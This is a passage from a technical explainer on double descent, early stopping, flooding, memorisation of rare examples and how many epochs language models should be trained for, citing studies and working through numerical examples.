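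Random labels make the approximation term zero, because a network whose last layer is all zeros gives every class a probability of exactly 1/10. With perfect sampling, the expected difference between the two losses would be a lower limit on the single-model gap. The sampling was only approximate, so the measured difference of 6.356 nats supports the view that this gap contributes much of the peak but does not prove it. Longer runs and smaller steps changed the averaged loss by at most 0.019 nats, but Cheng and Spiegel do not claim that their runs had converged. They also did not measure the batch regret or the prior cost, or show that the bound is close to the true loss. With 20 per cent random labels, the approximation term may also contribute.

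Averaging alone cannot explain the improvement. If 80 independent networks each put all their probability on a random class, averaging their predictions would give a loss of about 2.37 nats. The sample's loss was much closer to ln 10, so its individual networks must have spread their probability across classes on new photographs. The prior and the added noise probably kept their predictions less confident than those of the SGD networks. In a related experiment, averaging 16 ordinary SGD networks trained on random labels made the peak smaller but did not remove it.

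### Two kinds of complexity on one axis

Some of the classical double descent curves depend on what the horizontal axis counts. Belkin and colleagues also reported double descent for decision trees. They first gave a single tree more leaves, and when it could grow no further, they averaged more and more full-sized trees. *A U-turn on Double Descent* (Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar, 2023) varied leaves and trees separately. Adding leaves gave a U-shaped or steadily falling error curve, and adding trees only lowered the error. The second descent began wherever the experiment switched from adding leaves to adding trees, so switching earlier could move or remove the peak. Cheng and Spiegel's additional experiment with random forests uses the same combined axis, so the same objection applies.

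In linear regression, the switch happens automatically when the number of features passes n, the number of training examples. Up to that point, each new feature adds a weight to fit. Beyond it, the minimum-norm solution is equivalent to fitting one weight for each of n combinations of the features, and further features only improve those combinations. Curth and colleagues controlled the two effects separately and produced test-error curves with several peaks, including some away from the threshold.

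Curth and colleagues also replaced the number of model weights with an effective number of parameters, which applies when a prediction is a weighted sum of the training labels. To calculate it, they add up the squares of these label weights for each input, average the sums over the inputs and multiply by n, the number of training examples. With 10,000 examples, the nearest-neighbour rule has 10,000 effective parameters, and a rule that averages the ten nearest labels has 1,000. When they computed this number on new inputs and plotted test error against it, the double descent curves became ordinary U shapes.

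They left deep networks as an open question. The simplest form of the objection does not apply to Nakkiran and colleagues' experiments, which changed only the width, not the training method. But the regression example shows that a single setting can control two effects. Jeffares, Curth and van der Schaar extended the measure to neural networks in *Deep Learning Through A Telescoping Lens* (2024) by treating each small training step as approximately linear. They trained networks with one hidden layer to tell cats from dogs in CIFAR-10. Past the threshold, the effective number of parameters kept rising when measured on the training photographs but fell when measured on new ones.

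This supports the idea that wider networks can make simpler predictions on new inputs. But the experiment used squared loss, so the result may not hold for deep classifiers trained with cross-entropy. The objection is also about how to measure complexity, and someone choosing a network's width can still run into the peak whichever measure is best.

### What to do at the threshold

A network is probably near the threshold if it reaches zero training error only at the end of a long training run, or if a slightly narrower network cannot reach it. The simplest remedy is to make the network wider and check that its error on held-out data falls. This check is worth repeating after any change that makes the data harder to fit, because a network that was well above the threshold may now be close to it.

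Regularisation can help when a larger network is impractical. In the example with two weights, adding 0.01 times the squared length of the weight vector to the total squared error changes the best weights from (1, −20) to about (0.33, −6.7). The scores of the two training examples become about 0.33 and −0.33, so both predictions are still correct. The score of the new input changes from −9 to about −3.

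A fixed amount of weight decay does not always remove the peak. Nakkiran and colleagues still found double descent in convolutional networks trained with it, and in Liu and Lu's experiments, stronger weight decay moved the threshold to wider networks. It is therefore better to tune the strength of weight decay on held-out data for each network size.

According to *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025), we should no longer expect the peak under the usual combination of regularisation and early stopping. The paper also notes that studies of how language models improve with size generally don't show the peak. Language models may be too far from the threshold to show it, as the Pythia models were, since their training loss stayed far above its lower bound.

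The remaining option is to train several networks from different random starting weights and average their probabilities. If two networks assign probabilities of 0.9 and 0.001 to the correct label, their losses are 0.11 and 6.91 nats, with a mean of 3.51. Their average probability is 0.45, which gives a loss of 0.80. Averaging probabilities never gives a loss above the mean of the separate losses. It also preserves a perfect fit if every network assigns every training label a probability above ½.

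Averaging helps most when the networks make different mistakes. In *The Effect of Label Noise on the Information Content of Neural Representations*, Umar, Nando Tezoh and colleagues (2025) trained ten networks at each width and checked whether inputs that were close in one network's hidden features were also close in another's. Agreement was lowest near the peak in test error and higher in wider networks. With noisy labels, the logits still differed even between very wide networks, so averaging may still be useful there.

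Removing the peak completely can require averaging many networks. With 20 per cent random labels, Cheng and Spiegel found that test error fell steadily with width when they averaged 32 or 64 networks trained with SGD. The number of weights in a convolutional network grows roughly with the square of its width, so 32 networks take about as much compute to train as one network five or six times as wide. Averaging is therefore most attractive when memory limits the size of a single network, or when the networks already exist.

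## Deciding whether to stop before every label is fitted

Stopping training before a classifier fits every label may keep it from learning any wrong labels, but may also keep it from learning the only training example of some rare kind of input. Which effect matters more depends on the data.

### The case for stopping

Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), in *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression*, study a linear classifier with noisy labels. The features x are Gaussian, and the label y is +1 or −1 with probability

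Pr(y | x) = 1/(1 + e^(−y x·w*)),

where w* is a fixed vector of true weights. Even a classifier that used w* would get some new labels wrong. But if the features vary in at least as many directions as there are training examples, the training set is almost surely separable, and gradient descent eventually fits every label.

The simulation has 1,000 examples and 2,000 features. The i-th feature has variance 1/i². The first 100 true weights are 1 and the rest are 0. The best possible classifier is wrong on about 29 per cent of new examples. During training, the excess cross-entropy and the excess error on new data both became small, then rose as the classifier came to fit all the labels.

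Wu and colleagues prove that, for every problem of this type in which x·w* has finite variance, stopping at a well-chosen time brings the excess cross-entropy to zero as the number of examples n grows. The classifier also becomes *calibrated*, meaning that its probabilities match the true ones. Its excess error is at most √(2 × excess cross-entropy), so an excess cross-entropy of 0.005 nats limits the excess error to 10 percentage points.

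Stopping helps because it keeps the weights short. Let L(w) be the training loss and let w_t be the weights after t steps from zero with a small enough step size η. For any other weights u,

‖w_t − u‖²/(2ηt) + L(w_t) ≤ L(u) + ‖u‖²/(2ηt).

As long as L(w_t) is at least L(u), this implies ‖w_t − u‖ ≤ ‖u‖, so w_t is at most twice as long as u. If the true weights w* have finite length, we can take u = w* and stop when the training loss falls to L(w*). The classifier then fits the training set about as well as w* does, and its weight vector is not much longer than w*.

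If training continues to convergence, the weights keep growing and the classifier's probabilities tend to 0 or 1, even where the true probability is 0.6, so the classifier remains badly calibrated. Its cross-entropy on new data tends to infinity, because the probability it gives the correct label tends to 0 on the examples it misclassifies.

The error rate does not depend on the length of the weight vector, so it needs a separate argument. Wu and colleagues consider problems in which only a few directions carry information about the label and the total number of directions is proportional to n ln n, where n is the number of training examples. With high probability, every interpolating classifier has an excess error of at least a constant divided by √(ln n). Halving this bound requires raising n to the fourth power, for example from a thousand examples to a trillion. An interpolating classifier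 therefore needs a number of examples that is exponential in the accuracy required, while early stopping needs only polynomially many. The bound still tends to zero as n grows, so it does not contradict the theorems on benign overfitting.

These theorems show that a good stopping time exists, but it depends on the true weights. Nobody knows those in practice, so we would have to look for the stopping time using held-out data. The theorems also cover only linear classifiers, and the evidence for deep networks is mixed. *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?* proposes that large, competitive image classifiers gain nothing from stopping early. But *Benign Overfitting in Classification* (2022) reports that when 10 to 60 per cent of CIFAR-10 labels were flipped, a ResNet18's validation accuracy rose and then fell during 200 epochs of training.

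### How growing logits affect the test loss

Suppose a wrong training label causes a classifier to call every photograph in some region of the input space a dog, although they all show cats. One per cent of new photographs fall in this region, and the classifier gets all the others right. If the predicted class leads by t everywhere, the cross-entropy on new photographs is

0.99 ln(1 + e^(−t)) + 0.01 ln(1 + e^t).

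| Lead t | Training loss (nats) | Test cross-entropy (nats) | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.127 | 0.147 | 1% |
| 4.6 | 0.010 | 0.056 | 1% |
| 10 | 0.000045 | 0.100 | 1% |
| 20 | 0.000000002 | 0.200 | 1% |
| 100 | about 10⁻⁴³ | 1.000 | 1% |

Beyond t = 4.6, each further unit of lead adds about 0.01 nats to the test loss. At t = 69, the classifier has the same test loss as one that always gives both classes probability ½, even though it is right 99 per cent of the time. Held-out loss rose in the same way for Soudry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network.

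Temperature scaling can repair much of this damage after training. It multiplies all the logits by one constant, chosen to minimise the loss on held-out examples. At t = 20, the best constant is 0.23, which lowers the test loss from 0.200 to 0.056 nats. The scaling changes no predictions, so the error stays at 1 per cent. A correction that treated "cat" and "dog" predictions differently could lower the loss a little further, but no correction based only on the classifier's probabilities could remove it entirely, because the misclassified cats get the same probabilities as real dogs.

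*Rethinking Early Stopping* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2025) uses this distinction to split the expected loss into two parts. The *refinement error* is the lowest loss we could reach by replacing the classifier's probabilities with any function of them. The *calibration error* is the rest. Two classifiers with the same error rate can have different refinement errors. Suppose another classifier also gets 1 per cent of new photographs wrong, but all its mistakes are among the 2 per cent for which its logits are nearly tied. After temperature scaling, its test loss is about 0.014 nats, a quarter of the first classifier's.

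When Berta and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the two parts of the validation loss reached their lowest values at different epochs, so the epoch with the lowest total was a compromise between them. They therefore recommend choosing the epoch with the lowest validation loss *after* temperature scaling. On three image data sets, this gave a lower test loss than choosing by the unscaled loss and rescaling afterwards. It also helped on most of the larger tabular data sets, though the results on small or easy ones were less clear. A rising validation loss is therefore not a good enough reason to stop, because the model may still be getting better at telling the classes apart.

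In Wu and colleagues' setting, rescaling the weights would also keep the loss on new data from growing to infinity. It would not reduce the excess error of interpolating classifiers, because that error comes from the direction of the weights, which rescaling does not change.

### Weight penalties and flooding

A weight penalty has an effect similar to early stopping. Wu and colleagues compare gradient descent after t steps with the exact minimiser of the training loss plus (λ/2)‖w‖², where λ = 1/(ηt). For any smooth convex loss, the angle between the two weight vectors is at most 45°, and the gradient descent vector is between 0.585 and 3.415 times as long as the penalised one. In the earlier example with a single weight and a penalty of 0.01, the penalised loss was lowest at a weight of 3.36. Gradient descent with very small steps reaches 4.57 when ηt = 100, which is 1.36 times as large.

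On many separable data sets, we can match λ to t so that the distance between the two methods' weight vectors shrinks to zero. But Wu and colleagues also give a data set of two examples on which the distance grows without limit, though extremely slowly, however we match λ to t.

Neither method lets us set the final training loss directly. *Do We Need Zero Training Loss After Achieving Zero Training Error?* (Ishida, Yamane and colleagues, 2020) proposes a method that does, called *flooding*. It replaces the training loss J with |J − b| + b, where b is the chosen flood level. Training proceeds as usual while the loss is above b. If a batch's loss falls below b, for example to 0.03 when b = 0.05, the gradient changes sign and the next step raises the loss. Once the training loss reaches b, it hovers around that level for the rest of the run.

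Ishida and colleagues tested flooding on three artificial two-class problems after flipping 1, 5 or 10 per cent of the labels. The table gives test accuracy with 10 per cent of the labels flipped, both at the end of training and at the epoch with the best validation accuracy.

| Data | Final epoch: without / with flooding | Best epoch: without / with flooding |
|---|---|---|
| Two Gaussians | 78.4% / 83.6% | 81.1% / 83.9% |
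| Spirals | 82.4% / 87.6% | 84.5% / 88.0% |
| Sinusoid | 78.5% / 85.8% | 83.9% / 85.1% |

Flooding improved the final epoch more than early stopping did and made the choice of epoch less important. This helps because, as Ishida and colleagues point out, the best epoch in one run may not be the best in the next.

The best flood level rose with the share of flipped labels. On the spirals it averaged 0.03, 0.12 and 0.24 nats, roughly half to three-quarters of the loss that the flips make unavoidable on new data. That loss is the entropy the flips alone give the labels, 0.06, 0.20 and 0.33 nats.

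On standard image datasets with their original labels, the gains were smaller and less consistent. Flooding raised CIFAR-10 accuracy from 88.05 to 89.61 per cent with data augmentation and a decaying step size, but without them it made almost no difference (75.38 against 75.31 per cent).

The best flood level often left the training error at zero. In a two-class problem, for instance, a loss of 0.1 nats on every example still means that the correct class's logit is 2.25 higher than the other's. We can therefore keep the training loss above zero and still fit every label, and much of the benefit of flooding may come from limiting the logits rather than from leaving labels unfitted.

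### The case for fitting rare examples

*Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) argues that leaving labels unfitted can harm generalisation, even when those labels look like mistakes. Photographs of birds, for example, show many species from different angles and in different surroundings. A few of these combinations are common and many are rare. A training set will contain exactly one example of many of the rare combinations, and the rest of the data may be little help in labelling it.

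Suppose there are 1,000 training examples, and that the inputs include 100 rare groups that each make up 1 in 1,000 inputs and 5,000 rarer groups that each make up 1 in 100,000. The classifier labels inputs from any of these groups correctly only if it fits a training example from that group.

| | Atypical groups | Outlier groups |
|---|---|---|
| Number of groups | 100 | 5,000 |
| Frequency of each | 0.001 | 0.00001 |
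| Groups expected exactly once in training | 36.8 | 49.5 |
| Accuracy gained by fitting these single examples | 3.68 points | 0.05 points |

Only the atypical groups matter much for accuracy. But one example is not enough to determine how common its group is, so the classifier has to fit all 86 to gain the 3.7 points, even though fitting more than half of them barely improves accuracy.

Feldman expresses the average value of fitting a single example as

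τ₁ = E[α²(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹]/E[α(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹],

where α is the frequency of a randomly chosen group. This is the expected frequency of a group, given that exactly one of the n training examples comes from it. In the table it is 0.00043, or 0.43/n. Feldman also calculates it for 50,000 examples and 50,000 groups whose frequencies follow Zipf's law, under which the i-th most common group has a frequency proportional to 1/i. The value is then about 0.47/n, and about 17 per cent of the training examples are the only ones from their group. With ten classes, a classifier that does not fit these examples loses about 7 percentage points of accuracy. The lowest achievable error in this case is about 15 per cent.

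A similar argument applies to some wrong labels. Suppose an annotator flips 20 per cent of the labels in a two-class problem, and the only evidence of one example's class is its label. The label is right with probability 0.8, so the classifier should fit it. Predicting the other class would be right with probability 0.2, so not fitting the label lowers the probability of being right by 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, compared with 1 if there were no noise.

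But if a group has many training examples, the correct labels outnumber the wrong ones, and Feldman notes that memorising the wrong ones is then unnecessary and can be harmful. The argument therefore supports fitting isolated examples, not every label. It also holds only if fitting an example changes the predictions for the rest of its group. Nikolaou's memorise-and-smooth method returns a stored label only at the exact training input, so it would gain nothing from fitting isolated examples.

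In Wu and colleagues' model, no group of examples is isolated, because one set of true weights determines the label probabilities for every input. The other examples therefore help to show when a label is probably wrong. The two theories are compatible, and in practice the decision to stop early depends on whether wrong labels or rare cases reduce accuracy more on the data set.

### Measuring the value of memorised examples

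Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, tested the long-tail argument on real photographs. They defined the memorisation of a training example as the probability that a network classifies the example correctly when trained with it, minus the probability when trained without it. For example, if the probabilities are 0.95 and 0.10, the memorisation value is 0.85.

Retraining without each example in turn would take millions of runs, so Feldman and Zhang trained 2,000 networks on ImageNet and 4,000 on CIFAR-100, each on a random 70 per cent of the training data. They could then compare the networks trained with any given example to those trained without it. They could also use the same networks to measure how much each training example affects the accuracy on each test example.

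On ImageNet, about 32 per cent of the training photographs had a memorisation value of at least 0.3. These included mislabelled photographs and outliers, but removing them all lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with about 2.6 for removing the same number chosen at random.

Feldman and Zhang then looked for pairs in which a memorised training photograph raised the accuracy on a test photograph of the same class by at least 15 percentage points. In CIFAR-100 they found 1,015 pairs, involving 888 of the 10,000 test photographs. For 774 of those test photographs, only one training photograph had this effect. Removing the training photographs in these pairs, at most 2 per cent of the training set, lowered test accuracy from 76.06 to 73.52 per cent. Accuracy on the 888 test photographs fell from 72.14 to 45.38 per cent, which accounts for nearly all of the overall loss.

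Some of this effect comes from how the photographs were collected. Pairs with an effect above 40 percentage points were almost always near-duplicates or pictures taken together, which are common in CIFAR-100. More than 80 per cent of the pairs had weaker effects, and most of these showed similar objects in different photographs.

These experiments also do not directly measure what is lost by stopping early, because a network that stops early may still learn something from a photograph whose label it has not fitted, while it could learn nothing from a photograph removed from the training set.

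In *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, Becker, Konrad and colleagues (2026) kept all the photographs and discouraged memorisation instead. They gave each training photograph a second, random label and added an output layer trained to predict it from the network's last hidden features. The layer can succeed only if those features identify individual photographs. For a vision transformer trained normally on ImageNet, it predicted about 70 per cent of the random labels correctly. They then penalised the features whenever the layer succeeded, which could reduce its accuracy to chance.

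On ImageNet, the best penalty lowered training accuracy but raised test accuracy by 1.5 per cent, to 68.5 per cent. For a convolutional network on CIFAR-100, even weak penalties lowered test accuracy. Becker and colleagues suggest that memorisation helps when a data set has too few examples of some kinds of input. This fits Feldman's argument, since CIFAR-100 has 500 training photographs per class and ImageNet has about 1,280. But the two experiments also used different networks. The penalty did not affect training accuracy on CIFAR-100, so unfitted labels cannot explain the drop in test accuracy there. The penalty must have stripped the features of details that helped the network classify new photographs.

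*Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) suggests that memorising rare examples can also help a model with new combinations of rare features. However, a 2025 survey, *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail*, notes that memorisation may do harm when many labels are wrong, and that it is unclear how far the theoretical results apply to more typical data sets.

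### Do language models fit all their training labels?

A language model usually does not come close to fitting every next token during pretraining, when it learns from a large body of general text. Izzo's comparison showed that the loss of the Pythia models stays far above its entropy lower bound, which is close to zero. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) measured the loss of the 160-million-parameter Pythia model on a sample of its training text. The loss fell from 3.73 nats after 1,000 steps to 2.68 after 10,000. Both measurements come from early in training, but at a loss of 2.68 nats the model typically gives the correct token a probability of only 7 per cent.

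If a model is trained on each text only once, the loss on each batch is computed before the model has learned from those texts. The reported training loss is therefore practically a loss on new text, and early stopping has little overfitting to prevent. Consistent with this, *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining* (2025) found that dropout was unnecessary in single-pass pretraining and made the models worse.

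According to *Entropy-Guided Token Dropout* (2025), however, training for several epochs has become common as new high-quality text runs short, and developers repeat the best text in particular. Even after many epochs, a model may not fit every token. *The Holistic Storage of Verb+Up Phrases in Text-based and Audio-based Language Models* (2026) reports on models trained for 20 epochs on BabyLM, a deliberately small collection of text. The largest, with 1.3 billion parameters, ended with a training loss of 1.86 nats and a validation loss of 2.72. A model with 350 million parameters had a slightly lower validation loss, 2.66.

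A language model can memorise its training set if the set is small enough. Morris and colleagues found double descent when they varied the amount of training text. Loss on new text was highest when the information in the training set was close to the model's storage capacity, and it fell quickly once the data exceeded that capacity. They suggest that a model that can no longer store every example separately has to use what the examples have in common.

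Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, measured how repetition affects loss on new text. They trained models with 23 to 361 million parameters for up to 16 epochs and compared them with models of the same size trained once on different amounts of fresh text. A token in the second epoch was worth between 0.87 and 1.02 fresh tokens. The average value of all repeated tokens fell to half a fresh token after about four or five epochs in runs with up to 20 training tokens per parameter, counting repeats, and after about ten epochs in runs with 300.

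The extra loss, compared with training on the same amount of entirely fresh text, was approximately

0.0203 × [(R − 1)N/U]^1.07 bits per byte,

where R is the number of epochs, N the number of parameters and U the number of distinct tokens. With a billion distinct tokens, the formula gives:

| Parameters | 4 epochs | 16 epochs |
|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 0.006 | 0.031 |
| 300 million | 0.018 | 0.101 |

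Training has to stop sooner for larger models if the amount of text is fixed. In an experiment by Chai and Xiong with a billion distinct tokens, the best number of epochs fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to about 4 for one with 2 billion. Training for longer increased the loss on new text. They measured only this loss, so their results do not show how close the models came to fitting the training text.

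Regularisation can become useful again when data repeat. *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) lists carefully tuned dropout among the proposed remedies for the resulting overfitting. It also notes that diffusion language models, which learn to restore corrupted text, are far less prone to it than models that predict the next token.

Language models can fit every label in fine-tuning, which uses much less data. Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026), in *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, trained three pretrained models on written-out solutions to problems. Every run had 51,200 updates, so a run with more epochs used fewer examples. The table gives average accuracy on two mathematics competitions and a set of graduate-level science questions and, in brackets, the share of training tokens the model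 predicted correctly.

| Epochs | Examples | Olmo3-7B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51,200 | 17.2% (75.7%) | 15.0% (76.6%) | 8.4% (76.6%) |
| 8 | 6,400 | 36.5% (92.2%) | 33.4% (91.6%) | 29.1% (96.1%) |
| 16 | 3,200 | 38.5% (98.0%) | 37.6% (97.7%) | 25.7% (99.9%) |
| 32 | 1,600 | 38.8% (100%) | 36.2% (100%) | 22.9% (100%) |
| 128 | 400 | 38.4% (100%) | 30.4% (100%) | 12.4% (100%) |

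All three models did best near the point where they fitted every training token. Longer training on fewer examples made little difference to Olmo3-7B but harmed the other two. Because the number of examples fell as the number of epochs rose, the table cannot show whether fewer examples or more epochs caused the harm.

For Olmo3-7B, the validation loss rose substantially while accuracy on the problems improved, so stopping at the lowest validation loss would have produced a less accurate model. Part of the improvement came from learning to finish answers within the length limit. The model finished only 24 per cent of them after one epoch on 51,200 examples, but 89 per cent after 32 epochs on 1,600 examples. Kopiczko and colleagues suggest that repetition may bring out abilities the model already had from pretraining, but they leave the cause as an open problem.

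They recommend adding epochs until the model predicts nearly all the training tokens correctly. Published training recipes often stop much earlier. Olmo 3's developers fine-tuned it for two epochs on more than two million examples, and DeepSeek-R1's developers used two or three epochs. After two epochs, the models in this experiment predicted only about 80 per cent of their training tokens correctly.
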